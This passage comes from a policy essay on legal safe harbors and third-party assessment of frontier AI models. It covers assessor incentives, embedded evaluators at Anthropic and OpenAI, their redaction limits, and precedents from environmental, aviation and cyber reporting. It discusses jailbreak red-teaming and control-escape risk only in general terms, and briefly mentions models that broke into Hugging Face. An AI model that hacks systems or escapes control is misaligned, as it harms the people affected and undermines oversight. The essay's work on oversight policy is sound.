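An assessor would have to refer a model to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of determining that inadequate precautions posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The 72 hours start only when the assessor makes that determination, so a hesitant assessor could delay the deadline by ordering another test first. The bill sets no fine for a late referral, but the assessor could lose its license.

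An assessor would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, however careful it had been. It could keep the license only by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not carrying it out. An assessor therefore has a strong reason to look for flaws and record them. It might list 200 trivial jailbreaks to protect itself, but the list would help only if it had also recommended adequate fixes.

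Revocation may be too drastic for the government to use. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, which might support only two or three assessors. Federal prosecutors faced a similar problem with accounting firms. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large firms, and in 2005 prosecutors deferred prosecution of one of them, KPMG. The government would be more likely to act against an assessor if the rules included smaller sanctions, such as a six-month ban on new clients.

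### The risk of lenient auditors

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would not need a license but would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, Stanciuc reports. Evaluators would have the same 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

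*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on factory pollution in India that supports Bullock's worry. The state of Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers moved about half of 473 factories to a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accuracy.

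Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. But it does suggest that a ban on payment for good results is probably too weak, because a developer can obey the ban and still replace a strict auditor the next year.

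The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the Indian system, because the government could order an extra assessment to check an assessor's findings. But the developer would still choose its assessor. Congress could have the department collect the fees and assign assessors, perhaps for three years at a time, since an assessor needs months to learn a company's systems.

Rechecking is also harder for AI than for smoke. A second inspector can repeat the 100 jailbreak attempts, but there is no settled method for measuring the risk that a model will escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature for this reason. She wants companies to make the evidence public so that other researchers can work out the methods. A safe harbor that kept all findings secret would slow that work.

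### What embedded assessors may publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. No statute governs these arrangements, so the assessors' right to publish depends on their contracts.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, which would publish its results. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

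METR used this freedom in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The right to redact mattered more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible, but readers can't check it. METR was at least able to disclose that its conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

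METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had far fewer such gaps. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access may lead to more redaction, but the subjects also differed, and research speed is unusually sensitive.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks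 its role looks much like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but it cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

| Assessor | What the company can keep out of the report | What the assessor can reveal about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any nonpublic information | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence |
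| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information; employees' statements that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Nonpublic information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

The rule on employees' statements could keep an important kind of finding from being published. Suppose the red-teamer in the water-plant example told Apollo that a manager had overruled her. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other proof, such as the manager's email. Transluce's restriction is also serious, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype.

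Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

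Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This makes it harder for executives to hide a bad result. Directors will also know about the result, which could expose the company to punitive damages if they do nothing. The terms Transluce has published include nothing about reporting a danger to the government. A statute could give assessors the right to do so, since a company has little reason to offer it.

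### What happened in other industries

Since 1996, the EPA has offered lighter penalties to companies that report their own violations. A company that finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days, can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It may still have to give up any profit from the violation. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

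By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the policy to report violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In an EPA survey of users, 88 percent said they would use it again. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared cases under the policy with violations that the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more of them concerned paperwork than emissions. The comparison can't show whether companies hid their serious violations, fixed them quietly or had few to report.

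Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) examined which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to report themselves after recent enforcement and when they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The pair's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that companies that reported themselves later improved their compliance. So immunity can produce more reports, but it works best when a company thinks it might otherwise be caught.

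*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That would weaken a safe harbor under SB 53, because a developer that doesn't expect to be caught gains little by reporting its own violations.

Aviation has a better record of collecting reports. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the reports in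 1976.

NASA removes names from aviation safety reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension if it was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. NASA has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how common each danger is or how many crashes the program has prevented.

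An independent collector of reports would suit AI well, since a jailbreak of one model often works on others. But anonymity would be much harder to preserve with about five companies, because the description of a model may be enough to identify its developer. The incentives also differ, because the aviation program protects individual pilots, who have little to gain from an unsafe flight, while a developer may profit from releasing a flawed model.

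The FAA also lets airlines report their own violations, but a company can misuse such a program. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. It then flew the planes another 1,451 times, with an FAA supervisor's approval. After two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, the agency proposed a $10.2 million penalty, and Southwest paid $7.5 million. A frontier developer would be doing the same if it reported a jailbreak and left the model unchanged.

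The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of an attack, such as a hacker's internet address, without being sued for sharing them. The act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November with a short extension, so a company has to check that the protection is still in force before sharing.

Legal protection alone did not keep organizations sharing warnings. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of warnings shared through the government's automated system fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because a federal agency stopped contributing. Developers may be even less willing to share jailbreaks than companies are to share hackers' addresses, because a jailbreak reveals a weakness in the developer's own product.

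A 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies is a more useful precedent. It keeps a company's mandatory report out of court but leaves the underlying facts available to plaintiffs. The details of such a law can take years to settle, however. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in June 2026 that the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

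### A model clause

Congress could combine these features in a clause like this:

1. A developer may report a flaw that creates a catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within seven days of finding it.
2. No court may admit the report, or a document prepared solely for it, as evidence against the developer. Test records and testimony about the facts remain available.
3. The department will waive civil penalties for a violation disclosed in the report if the developer restricts the dangerous ability within 72 hours and reduces the risk to an approved level within 30 days.
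4. While the restriction works, the commerce secretary may not halt the model over that flaw without first giving the developer a chance to cure it.
5. The developer loses these protections if it knew of the flaw before release or withheld relevant results.
6. Victims keep their right to compensation. The department may warn other developers immediately and must publish a summary, without the method of attack, within 90 days.

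Suppose the red team finds the water-plant jailbreak ten days after release. The company reports it on day 14, after routing all requests about industrial equipment to an older model. By day 35, a new filter has reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 12 percent to 1 percent, which the department accepts. The company owes no penalty, even if the original filter did not meet a commitment in the company's framework. If a criminal had used the jailbreak on day 12, the plant's owners could still sue and use the red team's notes. In the original example, the company knew about the jailbreak before release, so the clause would not protect it.

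The opportunity to cure would probably be worth far more to the company than a waiver of SB 53's $1 million penalty. If it cut the risk of a 45-day halt from 10 percent to 5 percent, it would save the company about $62 million in revenue on average.

The clause has several weak points. A company could put its frankest analysis only in the protected report and keep its ordinary records vague. The approved level of risk would depend on which attacks the department tried, and criminals would try others. An act of Congress also wouldn't bind a European court that wanted to see the report.

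The fifth item creates a more serious problem. A developer loses protection for flaws it knew about before release, so it could postpone its hardest tests until afterward. Congress could deny protection to any company that skipped the tests promised in its framework, but a company might then promise fewer tests. The department would have to set a minimum amount of pre-release testing and update it as attack methods changed.
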